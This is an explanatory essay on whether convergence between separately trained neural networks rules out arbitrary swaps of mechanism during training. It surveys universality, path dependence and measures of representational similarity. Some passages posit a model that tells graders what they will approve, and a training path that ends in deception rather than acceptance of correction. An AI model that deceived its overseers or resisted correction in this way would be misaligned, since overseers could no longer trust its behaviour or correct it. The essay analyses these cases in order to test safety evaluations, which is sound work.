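# Does convergence between neural networks rule out arbitrary changes of mechanism?

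## Mechanism swaps and the argument from convergence

Convergence is the tendency of separately trained neural networks to become similar on the inside. They come to respond to the same properties of their inputs, and sometimes they combine those properties in the same way. Neural networks are the programs behind image recognition, chatbots and most other current AI. They learn their rules through training, which can keep changing those rules long after a network performs well. Convergence seems to be a reason to expect that such changes will lead to familiar rules. Whether that expectation is justified matters to anyone who tests a network at one point in its training and relies on the result later.

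### How training produces a network

A neural network takes in numbers, such as the brightness of each pixel in a picture, and does simple arithmetic on them, multiplying and adding layer by layer until the last layer produces an answer. The numbers it multiplies by are called weights, and a large language model has billions of them. The weights start out random, so the network's answers are random at first.

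Training repeats one procedure many thousands of times. The training program feeds the network a batch of examples and computes the loss $L$, a number that measures how wrong the answers were. For each weight $w$, it computes the slope $\partial L / \partial w$, which is how quickly the loss would rise if the weight increased slightly. It then moves every weight a small step in the direction that lowers the loss, to $w - \eta \, \partial L / \partial w$, where $\eta$ sets the size of the step. By the end of training, the loss is low and most of the answers are right.

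A run is one complete training of a network from a given starting point. The starting weights and the order of the data are usually random, and a single number called the seed fixes both. To test how much the seed matters, *PolyPythias* (van der Wal, Lesci and colleagues, 2025) compared fifty runs of small language models, ten seeds at each of five sizes, all trained on the same collection of text. At each size, nearly all the runs reached about the same accuracy on multiple-choice tests, but they often disagreed on individual questions. On a scale where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement, runs of the same size scored about 0.5 on two of the tests. So models with equal scores can still behave differently even on ordinary questions, at least when they are this small.

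### What is inside

When a network processes an input, each layer produces a list of numbers, called activations, which are the layer's representation of the input. A feature is a property of the input that the network encodes, usually as a direction in the activations, meaning a particular weighted sum of them. *Zoom In* (Olah, Cammarata and colleagues, 2020), an essay that set out a programme for studying networks part by part, described features in an image-recognition network that respond to curves, floppy ears and dog heads.

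Features in one layer connect to features in the next layer through the weights. A circuit is a connected set of features that carries out an identifiable computation. One circuit in the same network combines earlier features into a car detector, which responds to windows at the top of an image patch and wheels at the bottom.

A network's mechanism is the whole computation that turns its input into its output. Two networks can produce the same outputs by different mechanisms, just as two pupils can get the same answer to a sum by different methods.

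### One swap, in miniature

Suppose a network has to sort pictures into "circle" and "square", and in the training data every circle is red and every square is blue. Sorting by shape and sorting by color both fit the data perfectly.

| Picture | In the training data? | Rule on shape | Rule on colour |
|---|---|---|---|
| Red circle | yes | circle | circle |
| Blue square | yes | square | square |
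| Blue circle | no | circle | square |
| Red square | no | square | circle |

Both rules achieve the lowest possible loss. If a network used the shape rule early in training and the colour rule later, that would be a mechanism swap, in which one mechanism replaces another that does about equally well on the training data. The swap would show only when the network was given a blue circle or a red square. Such pictures are off-distribution, meaning unlike the network's training inputs.

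Scimeca, Oh and colleagues (2021) tested this example in *Which Shortcut Cues Will DNNs Choose?* They made pictures of simple objects in which colour, shape, size and orientation all predicted the label perfectly, and trained three different kinds of network on them. They then tested the networks on pictures where the cues pointed to different labels. All three kinds relied on colour most, consistently across ten random starts. Two of them relied on it so completely that they scored 33.3% when the right answer was the shape, which is the rate for guessing among three labels. The networks could have used shape to do the original task, but to get networks that relied on the less favoured cues, the researchers had to train on data in which only those cues predicted the label.

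This result supports convergence, since run after run learned the same rule, so the outcome was far from arbitrary. It is also a warning, because that rule was the wrong one if the designer intended the networks to use shape.

*Mechanistic Mode Connectivity* (Lubana, Bigelow and colleagues, 2022) offers a working test for whether two networks use the same mechanism. An experimenter changes one attribute of the inputs, such as the colour or the background, and checks whether each network's loss goes up. The networks count as mechanistically similar if exactly the same changes leave their loss unchanged. For example, randomly recolouring the circles and squares makes a network that classifies them by colour fail, but doesn't affect one that classifies them by shape. The test is coarse, because two networks with quite different circuits can still count as similar. It does detect the differences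 that matter off-distribution, provided someone thinks of the right attribute to change.

### Why ordinary checks miss it

Networks are usually tested on a random part of the data held back from training. In the miniature case the held-back part contains only red circles and blue squares, so both rules get full marks. *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks* (Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues, 2020) gives an example with pictures of stars and moons in which each kind of object always sat in particular corners. At least three rules fit those pictures, based on the object's shape, its position, or the number of white pixels, since the moons were smaller. A simple network did well on held-back pictures but did no better than guessing once the researchers moved the objects around, because it had learned position. No number of held-back pictures of the same sort would have revealed this.

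The mechanisms that matter for AI safety are those behind dispositions, which are lasting tendencies in how a model acts, such as honesty, refusing dangerous requests or pursuing a goal. A model that answers truthfully and one that gives whatever answer its graders will approve get the same marks as long as the graders can recognise the truth. Suppose a developer establishes, by careful off-distribution testing, that a model halfway through training is the truthful kind. If further training changes the mechanism, the developer's finding describes a mechanism the model no longer has, even though the loss is as low as before and the held-back test gives the same result.

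Networks reorganise themselves during training, sometimes abruptly. The best-known case is the formation of induction heads, small circuits in language models that continue a repeated pattern. If "the cat sat" occurred earlier in a text and "the cat" comes up again, the circuit raises the probability of "sat". One part of the circuit records which word came before each word, and the other uses those records to find what followed the current word last time. Olsson, Elhage and colleagues (2022), in *In-context Learning and Induction Heads*, found that these circuits form during a short period early in training, in language models of every size they examined that had more than one layer. During the same period, the models gained most of their ability to use earlier text to predict later text. Olsson and colleagues point out that unwanted behaviour could emerge just as abruptly.

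In that case the change left a visible bump in the loss and made the models better, so it was a reorganisation but not a swap between equally good mechanisms. An observer can infer from a bump that something has changed inside the network, but not how the network will now treat new inputs.

### The argument from convergence

If a swap could lead anywhere, a check made before it would be worth very little afterwards. The argument from convergence is an attempt to show that it cannot lead just anywhere:

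1. Separate runs, begun from different random weights, end up with similar representations, features and circuits.
2. A reorganisation within a run, or a further round of training, is another search under the same pressures: the same sort of data, the same architecture, the same loss.
3. Its result should therefore resemble what the network had before, or else what other runs find.
4. The resemblance extends to off-distribution behaviour, so the network will not end up with an arbitrary mechanism that agrees with the old one on the training data and departs from it elsewhere.

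The evidence must support the fourth step in particular, because without that step the argument covers only inputs on which everyone already knew the old and new mechanisms agree.

The claim that separately trained networks end up alike is about a decade old. In *Convergent Learning*, Li, Yosinski and colleagues (2015) trained four image-recognition networks that differed only in their random starting weights. All four got between 58.6% and 58.9% of test images right. The researchers then matched each unit in one network with the unit in another whose activity tracked it most closely. In the first layer, the best pairs had correlations near 1 and the worst about 0.3. The networks shared a core of features, but each also had some of its own. Olah and colleagues later generalized the idea as universality, the claim that analogous features and circuits form across different models and tasks.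 They had seen curve detectors in several architectures, but they called their evidence anecdotal.

Universality has since become a working assumption of the field. *Mechanistic Interpretability for Neural Networks* (2026) describes it as a fundamental premise because, without it, researchers might have to decipher every network from scratch. This is a good reason to hope that universality is true, but it is not evidence for it.

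*The Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (Huh, Cheung and colleagues, 2024) presents the most ambitious version of the convergence claim. It proposes that networks trained on different data, even pictures and text, are converging on a shared statistical model of reality as they become more capable. *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (2026) re-examines the measurements behind that proposal.

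Convergence is a matter of degree, and it need not be steady. Fehlauer, Mahowald and Pimentel (2025), in *Convergence and Divergence of Language Models under Different Random Seeds*, measured how much the predictions of language models trained from different seeds differed at successive points in training. The predictions converged, diverged sharply, and then slowly converged again. The smaller models never fully reconverged, and predictions for rare words converged less reliably than those for common ones.

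Huh and colleagues name three pressures that could drive separate networks together. A network that must do many tasks has fewer workable solutions open to it, a larger network is more likely to be able to reach the best one, and training favours simple solutions over complicated ones. A reorganisation within a run is a search under these same pressures as long as the data and the loss stay the same. The pressures are a weaker guide when a developer trains a finished model further on new data or for a new objective, because some of them have then changed. A reorganisation also starts from trained weights, whereas a fresh run starts from random ones, and the argument holds only if that difference doesn't matter much. Researchers use the term "path dependence" for the final model's sensitivity to such details of its training.

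Even if the first three steps hold, they imply only that the result should resemble either what was there before or what other runs find, and these can differ. Suppose a network currently relies on shape, but nearly every other run ends up relying on colour. Convergence then gives a reason to expect this network to swap to colour. The swap would not be arbitrary. A developer could have predicted it by testing other finished runs on blue circles, but not by testing only this network before the swap.

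Huh and colleagues themselves note that networks can produce the same outputs on the training data and still differ inside. Networks that are alike inside on familiar inputs may also still differ on unfamiliar ones. In the colour experiment, the runs agreed on the mixed pictures too. By contrast, D'Amour, Heller and colleagues (2020), in *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning*, trained networks for image recognition, medical imaging, language tasks and prediction from health records, changing only incidental choices such as the seed, and found that the networks did equally well on held-back data but differed from one another on tests that departed from it. More recently, *Convergence Without Understanding* (2026) reported that language models of 1.5 to 72 billion weights represent their inputs in similar ways but reason from them differently.

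These findings may be compatible. Every run may learn the same rule when that rule is much easier to learn than its rivals, as colour was, but the outcome may depend on the seed when several rules are about equally easy. Scimeca and colleagues saw a hint of this when they moved from coloured shapes to photographs of faces. In the photographs, no single cue dominated, and one of their three kinds of network varied somewhat more from run to run, though the order of preference among the cues stayed the same.

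## Stating which kind of convergence is claimed

Studies of convergence can seem to disagree simply because they compare different things. Van der Wal and colleagues compared the answers that language models gave, Li and colleagues compared the activity of single units, and Scimeca and colleagues compared the rules that networks used once the cues pointed to different answers. Two networks can match in one of these respects and differ in another, so anyone who argues from convergence has to say what converges.

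### Seven ways to be the same

Two networks can have the same:

1. weights;
2. representations, meaning that an input produces the same activations in both, or activations that a simple transformation turns into one another;
3. features;
4. circuits;
5. algorithm, the step-by-step procedure, whichever parts carry it out;
6. outputs on inputs like the training data;
7. outputs off-distribution.

If two networks have the same architecture and equal weights, they also match in every other sense, because they do the same arithmetic on every input. Separate training runs don't end with equal weights, but the resulting networks could still agree on every output. For example, swapping two units in a layer, along with all their connections, rearranges the weights without changing the outputs.

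If two networks have the same activations in their last hidden layer on a set of inputs, and turn those activations into answers in the same way, they must give the same answers on those inputs. This doesn't guarantee that they will agree on other inputs. A researcher who has compared them only on red circles and blue squares still doesn't know how either will treat a blue circle.

Inferring a network's mechanism from its outputs is much harder than the reverse. In *Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks*, Sun and Toneva (2026) built networks that check whether a list of ten numbers contains each number from 1 to 10 exactly once. They wrote six procedures, four that sort the list and two that look for duplicates by counting. They made 100 networks from each procedure, with different weights and architectures. All 600 were right at least 96% of the time, so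 you can't tell from a good score whether a network sorts or counts.

Outputs don't determine the circuit either, even within one network. In *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025) trained a network with two hidden layers of three units each to compute XOR, a function that is true when exactly one of its two inputs is true. They ran every possible circuit without the rest of the network. Eighty-five circuits got every answer right, and on average each had more than 500 consistent interpretations of its units as logic gates. As they increased the size of the hidden layers from two units to five, the median number of interpretations rose from 38 to 910,000, and no network had just one. Training a network on several functions at once reduced the number, which fits Huh and colleagues' suggestion that fewer solutions work for many tasks at once.

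These networks are tiny, and nobody can list all the circuits of a large one. But Méloux and colleagues found 3,209 working circuits in just the last few layers of a larger network that tells handwritten 0s from 1s. Anyone who claims that two networks share a circuit therefore needs a rule for choosing which circuits to compare, because otherwise they could produce a match by searching thousands of candidates for similar ones.

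Networks can also share features but encode them differently. In *Grokking vs. Learning*, Manning-Coe, Gliozzi and colleagues (2025) compared networks that learned steadily with networks that "grokked", meaning they fitted their training examples early but only much later, often abruptly, began to get new examples right. Both kinds learned the same features, but under some conditions the researchers could compress the steadily trained networks five times as much as the grokked ones.

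The link between representations and algorithms is closer, and Sun and Toneva prove limits on it for two networks that do the same task. Leaving out several error terms, one of the limits is

$$d_{\text{alg}} \le d_{\text{repr}} + \kappa_1 + \kappa_2.$$

Here $d_{\text{repr}}$ is the error left when a linear formula predicts each network's activations from the other's. The term $d_{\text{alg}}$ is the distance between the set of networks that could implement one algorithm and the set that could implement the other. The terms $\kappa_1$ and $\kappa_2$ measure how widely the networks within each set differ from one another. So similar representations imply similar algorithms, as long as each algorithm is described precisely enough to keep $\kappa_1$ and $\kappa_2$ small. Under a second limit, very different representations imply different algorithms, again up to error terms. Both limits apply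 only to inputs that belong to the task.

Sun and Toneva also applied their method to two families of language models, GPT-2 and Pythia, which had to complete sentences like "When John and Mary went to the store, John gave the drink to". Their score is near 1 when there is no evidence in the representations that two models work differently, and near 0 when there is clear evidence. Models averaged 0.73 and 0.92 within the two families but only 0.13 between them, and earlier studies of the circuits had found the same division. Convergence within a model family therefore doesn't guarantee convergence in general.

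The model's outputs on off-distribution inputs ultimately matter most to a developer worried about swaps of mechanism. If a reorganisation replaced a circuit without changing the output for any input, every earlier test of the model's behaviour would still be valid. Convergence at the other levels is useful as evidence about off-distribution outputs.

### Strong and weak universality

Chughtai, Chan and Nanda (2023), in *A Toy Model of Universality*, distinguish strong and weak versions of the universality hypothesis. Strong universality holds that the same features and circuits arise in all networks trained in similar ways. Weak universality holds that such networks share underlying principles, in practice a family of algorithms, but that the features and circuits that implement them vary somewhat arbitrarily between networks.

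Clock arithmetic shows how the weak form can hold where the strong form fails. Suppose a network must add two numbers $a$ and $b$ on a clock with 113 hours, so that it starts again from 0 after 112. Networks that learn this task turn each number into angles, combine the angles, and give every possible answer $c$ a score made up of terms like

$$\cos\left(\frac{2\pi k\,(a+b-c)}{113}\right).$$

Each whole number $k$ corresponds to a hand that goes round at a different speed, and a network uses only a few of them. Chughtai and colleagues showed that this method is a special case of an algorithm that works for any finite group. A group is a set of operations, such as rotations or reshufflings, in which doing one after another has the same effect as a single operation in the set. Their networks consistently learned this algorithm, but the seed affected which circuits (the counterparts of the values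 of $k$) each network learned, how many it learned, and in what order.

Each term is largest at the correct answer whatever $k$ is, so two networks that carry out the method exactly will agree on all 12,769 possible pairs of numbers, even if they use different values of $k$. Weak universality is enough here because the algorithm determines the answer to every input the network could receive.

Weak universality supports the argument from convergence only if the shared description of the algorithm is detailed enough to predict what the networks will do with a blue circle. A loose description such as "find a visible property that separates the classes and sort by it" fits both the network that sorts by colour and the one that sorts by shape. At the extreme, as Sun and Toneva point out, a description of the outputs alone fits every circuit that produces them.

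The definitions vary a little. In *Understanding AI from the Inside*, Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) use "strong universality" for convergence of representations rather than of features and circuits. They consider the weak form better supported, and report that recent studies found the similarity measurements behind the strong form to be fragile. In *Mechanistic Interpretability for AI Safety*, Bereska and Gavves (2024) also found evidence for the weak form but not the strong. Their definition of the strong form covers only networks trained on similar tasks and data with similar techniques, so it excludes a finished model that a developer trains further on quite different data.

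### Path dependence

Universality is about where training ends up. A developer who tests a model halfway also needs to know how the end of a run depends on what came before. Hebbar and Hubinger (2022), in *Path dependence in ML inductive biases*, break this path dependence down into separate questions. Four of them matter most here:

- How much do the final models differ when only the seed changes?
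- How much do they differ when the setup changes slightly, as when two laboratories follow the same broad recipe but implement it differently?
- Do the differing models fall into a few distinct clusters, or do they spread out along a range?
- Do circuits from early in training survive to the end, or do later circuits replace them?

Their example of clusters is how networks store the fact that apples are red. Some might use two neurons in the third layer and others an attention head (a component that moves information between words) in the second, with no networks in between. If such clusters are stable, a weak intervention during training fades as further training returns the network to its old solution, while a strong enough intervention moves the network to the other cluster, where it stays.

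Hebbar and Hubinger suspect that the answers to these questions tend to go together, so that one could speak of a general degree of path dependence. They say they have no proof of this and that the properties might vary separately. In particular, they distinguish consistency over time (how well the middle of a run predicts its end) from consistency between runs (how well the end of one run predicts the end of another). Placing every training process on a single scale from low to high path dependence assumes that more of one kind of consistency means less of the other, and they leave open whether it does.

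Comparisons of finished networks measure how consistent separate training runs are with each other, but a developer who relies on a test from halfway through training needs the network's mechanism to stay the same for the rest of that run.

### A swap that happens in every run

Hebbar and Hubinger illustrate the possibilities with three imaginary training histories, in which the letters A to E stand for components a network might develop.

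In the simplest history, a network learns A and B, and the final network is the same whichever it learns first. A change to the training procedure that makes A appear before B therefore doesn't affect the final network.

In another possible training history, mechanism A helps C to form and B helps D, but C and D exclude each other, so whichever of A and B gets ahead early can decide the outcome. Suppose C makes a model accept correction and D makes it deceptive. A developer who finds C late in training can then be fairly confident that the finished model will have it too, though another laboratory's run may end with D. Even this confidence depends on when training stops, because a longer run might have moved the model from one apparent end state to the other.

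In the remaining history, some runs again have C and others have D. Then a new component, E, forms in every run and destroys whichever the run has, so all runs end with E.

After a hundred such runs, the finished networks could have the same features and circuits and give the same outputs on every input, familiar or not. Any comparison of the final models would show complete convergence. But a developer who had found C halfway through training, and had established that C made the model safe, would have lost that safety property along with C, even though it had seemed stable until E appeared.

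The argument from convergence allows for this, since its third step holds even if the reorganised network resembles only what other runs find. Crossing the two kinds of consistency gives four possibilities:

| | Runs end alike | Runs end differently |
|---|---|---|
| The mechanism lasts to the end of the run | No swap, and one run predicts another | No swap, but early chance events decide the outcome (the fork) |
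| A late change replaces the mechanism | A swap with a predictable result (E takes over) | An arbitrary swap |

Evidence that runs end up alike counts against everything in the right-hand column, including the arbitrary swap, but it doesn't help decide between the two rows on the left. Convergence is therefore evidence against arbitrary swaps, but not against swaps in general.

A developer could check in advance whether E is safe only by examining a finished model that has developed E. Hebbar and Hubinger raise the possibility that some general-purpose circuitry forms late in training and displaces many older circuits because it handles more cases with fewer weights. If only the most capable models developed such circuitry, the first developer to train one would have no earlier model to check. And if E turned out to be unsafe, convergence would make matters worse, because retraining with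 a different seed would produce E again.

### Replies to the analysis

In a comment on the post, Robert Kirk questioned whether one answer holds for all of machine learning. He thought it more likely that some training processes are highly path-dependent and others are not. His example was reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from rewards for its own actions and different seeds often lead to quite different results. Hubinger agreed and added that developers should treat path dependence as something they can influence by their choice of training process.

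Another commenter argued that reinforcement learning might differ from ordinary text prediction. A model trained to predict a fixed collection of text has no effect on that text, but in reinforcement learning the model's behaviour affects the data it learns from next, so a small early difference can grow as training continues. This weakens the second step of the argument from convergence, because two reinforcement-learning runs may start under the same pressures and gradually create different ones. Convergence in text prediction may therefore be weak evidence about the later stages of training, where developers often use reinforcement learning to shape a model's dispositions.

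Kirk also pointed out that it is hard to prove a process is not path-dependent. One would have to show that two models are equivalent on practically all inputs, and since their weights will almost certainly differ, the equivalence would have to hold at some more abstract level. Showing that the process is path-dependent takes only one well-chosen input on which the models disagree. So a failure to find differences between runs is convincing only to the extent that the search was thorough.

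Two commenters disagreed about what agreement between seeds can establish. One was willing to bet that most current architectures show basically no path dependence, since results replicate so well. The other replied with a small network that learns to separate two classes of points. When the commenter first trained it for about 100 steps with a penalty on large weights and then removed the penalty, it drew a different boundary than it did under normal training, and that boundary was still there at least 5,000 steps later. The commenter argued that even if all but one in a thousand trillion random starts led to the same end state, a simple intervention like this could still lead to a different one.

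The first commenter accepted that such an intervention would probably work, but would not call it path dependence, because the path hardly matters for runs that begin in the usual way. The toy example shows that training from already trained weights can lead to a result that random starts do not reach, though one example can't establish how common such cases are. Agreement among ordinary runs is therefore weak evidence about where further training will take a model that someone has already trained, perhaps with special penalties or hand-picked examples.

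What would support the argument from convergence, or undermine it, thus depends on the level at which someone makes the comparison:

| Level | Would count for the argument | Would count against it |
|---|---|---|
| Weights | Runs that end with equal weights, apart from the order of the units | Little, since different weights can give the same outputs |
| Representations | Runs that stay similar on unfamiliar inputs | Runs that are similar on familiar inputs and dissimilar on others |
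| Features | The same features in nearly every run, with the same effect on the output | Important features that only some runs learn, or that runs use differently |
| Circuits | The same circuit in nearly every run, chosen by a rule fixed in advance | Different circuits that give different answers on unfamiliar inputs |
| Algorithm | A shared algorithm, described precisely enough to predict answers to new inputs | Rival algorithms that fit the training data equally well, each found in some runs |
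| Outputs on training-like inputs | Very little, since rival mechanisms agree here anyway | Runs that disagree even here |
| Outputs off-distribution | Runs that agree on inputs chosen to separate the rival mechanisms, including runs that start from trained models | Runs with equally low loss that disagree on such inputs |

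## Measuring whether two networks represent inputs alike

The argument from convergence starts from the claim that separate training runs end up with similar representations. Most of the evidence for that claim rests on two measures of similarity, neighbour overlap and CKA. In 2026 several groups re-examined both and found that scores can depend on the width of the networks, the number of layers and the number of inputs, as well as on any real similarity.

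Researchers feed the same $n$ inputs to both networks and calculate, within each network, how similar the activations are for each pair of inputs. This gives an $n$ by $n$ table for each network, and the two tables can be compared however wide the layers are. The activations themselves can't be compared directly, because the fifth unit in one network has no special relation to the fifth unit in another, and one layer may have 768 units where the other has 4,096. The method also works for a vision network and a language model if the vision network is given pictures and the language model is given their captions.

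### Neighbour overlap, by hand

Take an input $i$ and find the $k$ other inputs whose activations lie closest to its own in network A. Call this set $N_A(i)$, and let $N_B(i)$ be the corresponding set in network B. Neighbour overlap is the share of neighbours the two sets have in common, averaged over all inputs:

$$\text{overlap} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\frac{|N_A(i)\cap N_B(i)|}{k}.$$

Suppose each network has a single unit, so that its representation of a picture is one number, and the inputs are five pictures:

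| | Cat | Dog | Wolf | Car | Lorry |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Network A | 0 | 2 | 3 | 9 | 10 |
| Network B | 1 | 0 | 11 | 5 | 7 |

With $k = 2$, the neighbours are:

| Picture | Two nearest in A | Two nearest in B | Shared |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cat | dog, wolf | dog, car | 1 of 2 |
| Dog | wolf, cat | cat, car | 1 of 2 |
| Wolf | dog, cat | lorry, car | 0 of 2 |
| Car | lorry, wolf | lorry, cat | 1 of 2 |
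| Lorry | car, wolf | car, wolf | 2 of 2 |

The average is 0.5, exactly what chance would give, so it doesn't show even moderate agreement. Each picture has four possible neighbours, so two lists of two drawn at random share one neighbour on average. In general, the chance level is $k/(n-1)$, the probability that a neighbour in A is also on a random list for B.

With $k = 1$, three of the five pictures have the same nearest neighbour in both networks, so the overlap is 0.6, against a chance level of 0.25. The networks therefore look related at $k = 1$ but unrelated at another value of $k$, and five pictures are far too few to settle which is right.

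### CKA

Centred kernel alignment, or CKA, uses every pair of inputs. First subtract from each unit its average activation over all the inputs. Then, for inputs $i$ and $j$, multiply their activations unit by unit and add up the products. The result, $K_{ij}$ for network A and $L_{ij}$ for network B, is large when the two inputs differ from the average in the same way. The linear form of CKA measures how well the two tables match:

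$$\text{CKA} = \frac{\sum_{i,j} K_{ij}L_{ij}}{\sqrt{\sum_{i,j} K_{ij}^2}\,\sqrt{\sum_{i,j} L_{ij}^2}}.$$

The measure is 1 when one table is a multiple of the other. When each network has a single unit, it equals the squared correlation between the two rows of numbers, which is 0.17 for the five pictures.

Rotating a representation or scaling it evenly leaves CKA unchanged, but stretching some distances more than others changes it. Neighbour overlap changes only when a distortion alters which inputs are nearest to one another. Huh and colleagues tried CKA first and saw only a very weak trend, even among models of the same kind, so they switched to neighbour overlap. They argued that the precise similarity between unrelated things, such as an orange and Bill Gates, may not matter. That is reasonable, but the best-known evidence for the Platonic representation hypothesis therefore comes from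 the less strict measure.

### The starting point: pictures and captions

Huh and colleagues first compared 78 vision networks on 1,000 photographs of places, with $k = 10$. The networks that did well on more of 19 other visual tasks were more alike. However, the networks differed in more than competence, since one had random weights and many had trained on synthetic pictures.

Their better-known comparison used 1,024 pictures from Wikipedia and their captions. For each pair of vision network and language model, they computed the overlap between every pair of layers and kept the highest score. The better a language model was at predicting text, the more closely its neighbours among the captions matched a vision network's neighbours among the pictures, even though the language models had learned from text alone.

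The highest scores were only about 0.16 out of a maximum of 1. Chance would give 10/1,023, or about 0.0098, so these scores were about sixteen times higher than chance, but most neighbours were still not shared. Huh and colleagues left open whether 0.16 means strong alignment plus noise or poor alignment with major differences still to explain.

Further training can make a network's representations less similar to those of other networks. The CLIP vision networks, which learn from pictures and captions together, matched the language models best. They matched them less well after further training on the narrower task of sorting pictures into categories.

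### How unrelated networks get high scores

*Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (Gröger, Wen and Brbić) identified two ways in which larger networks can score higher on similarity measures without representing inputs any more alike.

One is width. In any finite set of inputs, two unrelated units show some small correlation by accident, and CKA adds up the squares of all these accidents. If both layers become ten times as wide, there are a hundred times as many pairs of units, while the denominator of the formula grows only about tenfold. The chance score therefore rises roughly tenfold too. For layers of width $d$ whose units vary independently, it is about

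$$\frac{d}{n}$$

as long as $d$ is well below $n$. With 100 such units and 1,024 inputs, two unrelated networks would have a CKA of about 0.1. In the comparison of pictures and captions, $d/n$ ranged from 0.19 to 8, so the chance scores there could be very large. Chance neighbour overlap doesn't depend on width at all. The researcher chooses both $k$ and $n$ and can hold them fixed from one pair of networks to the next.

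Depth also inflates the scores. Nobody knows in advance which layer of one network should match which layer of another, so researchers commonly compare every pair and report the highest score. A network with 32 layers and one with 24 give 768 pairs, and the highest of 768 chance scores tends to be higher than the highest of ten. Gröger and colleagues showed this with simulated networks whose layers contained only random numbers. The highest CKA score rose as the number of layers increased from 2 to 128. Since deeper networks are usually wider, the effects of depth and width add up.

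### Calibration

Their remedy is to measure chance instead of deriving it. It has four steps:

1. Compute the score exactly as it will appear in the results, including any search for the best pair of layers.
2. Shuffle the inputs of network B, so that (say) the picture of a bridge now goes with the caption of a frog, and compute the score again in the same way. Use the same shuffle for every layer. Repeat this 200 times.
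3. Put the real score and the 200 shuffled ones in order and find the threshold $c$ that at most 5% of them exceed.
4. Rescale the real score $s$ so that the threshold becomes 0 and a perfect match stays at 1:

$$s_{\text{cal}} = \max\left(\frac{s-c}{1-c},\,0\right).$$

Suppose two wide networks have a CKA of 0.60 and the threshold is 0.50. The calibrated score is then (0.60 − 0.50)/(1 − 0.50), or 0.20. A CKA of 0.48 would be below the threshold, so the calibrated score would be 0. Shuffling breaks any real relation between the networks but leaves their widths, depths and activations unchanged, so any similarity that remains is due to chance. The researcher must also repeat the search for the best layer after each shuffle. When Gröger and colleagues calibrated each pair of layers separately and then took the best, depth still inflated the scores.

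They applied this to 204 pairings of vision networks and language models, using the same pictures and captions as before. For each measure, they tested how closely the score followed the ranking of the language models by ability. After calibration, the correlation fell from 0.86 to 0.45 for linear CKA and from 0.89 to 0.39 for Procrustes distance, which rotates one representation onto the other and measures the remaining difference. The correlation stayed near 0.85 for neighbour overlap. Video networks paired with language models gave similar results.

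Gröger and colleagues concluded that models converge on which inputs are neighbours but not on the inputs' overall arrangement, which they called the Aristotelian representation hypothesis. This is a weaker claim than convergence on the overall arrangement, because networks that share an arrangement must also share neighbours, but networks can share neighbours and still differ in arrangement. They add that there is no true scale of similarity to check against, so calibration can give evidence for or against convergence but can't prove it.

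### Which inputs are related, and how far apart they are

Neighbour overlap is local and ignores distances, while CKA is global and uses them, so switching from one to the other changes two things at once. *What Converges in the Platonic Representation Hypothesis?* (You, Jang and colleagues, 2026) aims to separate these two differences.

Comparing minimum spanning trees gives a global measure that ignores distances. A minimum spanning tree is the shortest set of links that connects all $n$ inputs, and it always has $n-1$ links. The score is the share of links that two networks' trees have in common. For the five pictures, network A links cat to dog, dog to wolf, wolf to car, and car to lorry. Network B links dog to cat, cat to car, car to lorry, and lorry to wolf. They share two of their four links, so the score is 0.5.

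On the same 204 pairings, the trees matched better than chance every time, and the match generally improved with the size of the models. You and colleagues then required distances to agree too. They multiplied each shared neighbour or link by

$$\exp\left(-\frac{|\log d_A - \log d_B|}{\tau}\right),$$

where $d_A$ and $d_B$ are its lengths in the two networks, each relative to a typical large distance in that network. A smaller $\tau$ is stricter: at $\tau = 0.01$, a mismatch of 1% cuts the weight to about 0.37. At that setting only 5.8% of the original neighbour score was left, and 5.5% of the tree score.

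A stricter standard lowers the score of any imperfect match, so the drop alone is weak evidence. The advantage of larger models also shrank, for both neighbours and trees, which is stronger evidence. You et al. conclude that networks converge on which inputs are related, locally and globally, but much less on how far apart the inputs are.

The evidence for the global half of that conclusion is weaker than it looks. A minimum spanning tree always links each input to its nearest neighbour, so two networks with the same nearest neighbours automatically share much of their trees. In the five-picture example, both shared links connect a picture to its nearest neighbour. In *From Plato to Aristotle*, Shi, Han and colleagues (2026) checked 136 pairings and found that about 88% of the shared links were nearest-neighbour links. In nearly every pairing, there were more of the remaining shared links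 than expected by chance, so some global agreement is real, but they could not establish that it grows with model size.

### Whether calibration removes too much

Shi and colleagues also questioned the loss of the global trend. They derived the exact average of CKA over all possible shuffles,

$$\frac{\sqrt{D_A D_B}}{n-1},$$

where $D_A$ and $D_B$ are the effective dimensions of the two layers, roughly the number of directions along which the activations vary substantially. This differs from layer to layer. When the reported score is the best over all layers, the threshold tends to follow the pair of layers with the highest chance score, and that need not be the pair with the best real match.

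Suppose a small model has a best score of 0.50 and a threshold of 0.30, and a larger one has a best score of 0.55 and a threshold of 0.42. Calibration turns the best scores into 0.29 and 0.22, so the larger model now ranks below the smaller one. Yet its threshold may be higher only because one of its layers, which had no part in the best match, became more likely to score high by chance.

Something like this happened in several families of language models. In the table, 1 means that similarity to the vision networks rose with every increase in model size, and −1 means that it fell with every increase.

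| Family | Trend in best CKA before calibration | After calibration |
|---|---|---|
| BLOOMZ | 0.89 | −0.02 |
| LLaMA-1 | 0.68 | −0.85 |
| OpenLLaMA | 0.88 | 0.18 |
| Pythia | 0.93 | 0.89 |

When Shi and colleagues fixed the layer in advance, halfway through the network or at the end, calibration did not change the direction of the trend in any of the four families. They therefore regard global convergence as an open question, which seems right. Their results don't establish global convergence either, since the LLaMA-1 and OpenLLaMA families had only three sizes each, too few for any trend to be statistically significant.

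They also found that clipping extreme activations before comparing networks, as Huh and colleagues had done, can reverse the trends in both measures. At the middle layer of the BLOOMZ models, the trends in CKA and neighbour overlap were 0.70 and 0.84 with clipping, and −1.00 and −0.92 without it. So even the trend in neighbour overlap, which had survived calibration, can depend on how a researcher prepares the activations.

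### From a thousand inputs to fifteen million

Among 1,024 inputs, the ten nearest neighbours of a picture are the nearest 1%. If the collection has only a few cars, the nearest neighbour of a car is probably another car in both networks, because there is nothing closer. With millions of pictures, the two networks may give nearest neighbours that are both sensible but don't match. The vision network may place a car closest to another car seen from the same angle, while the language model places its caption closest to one that mentions the same make.

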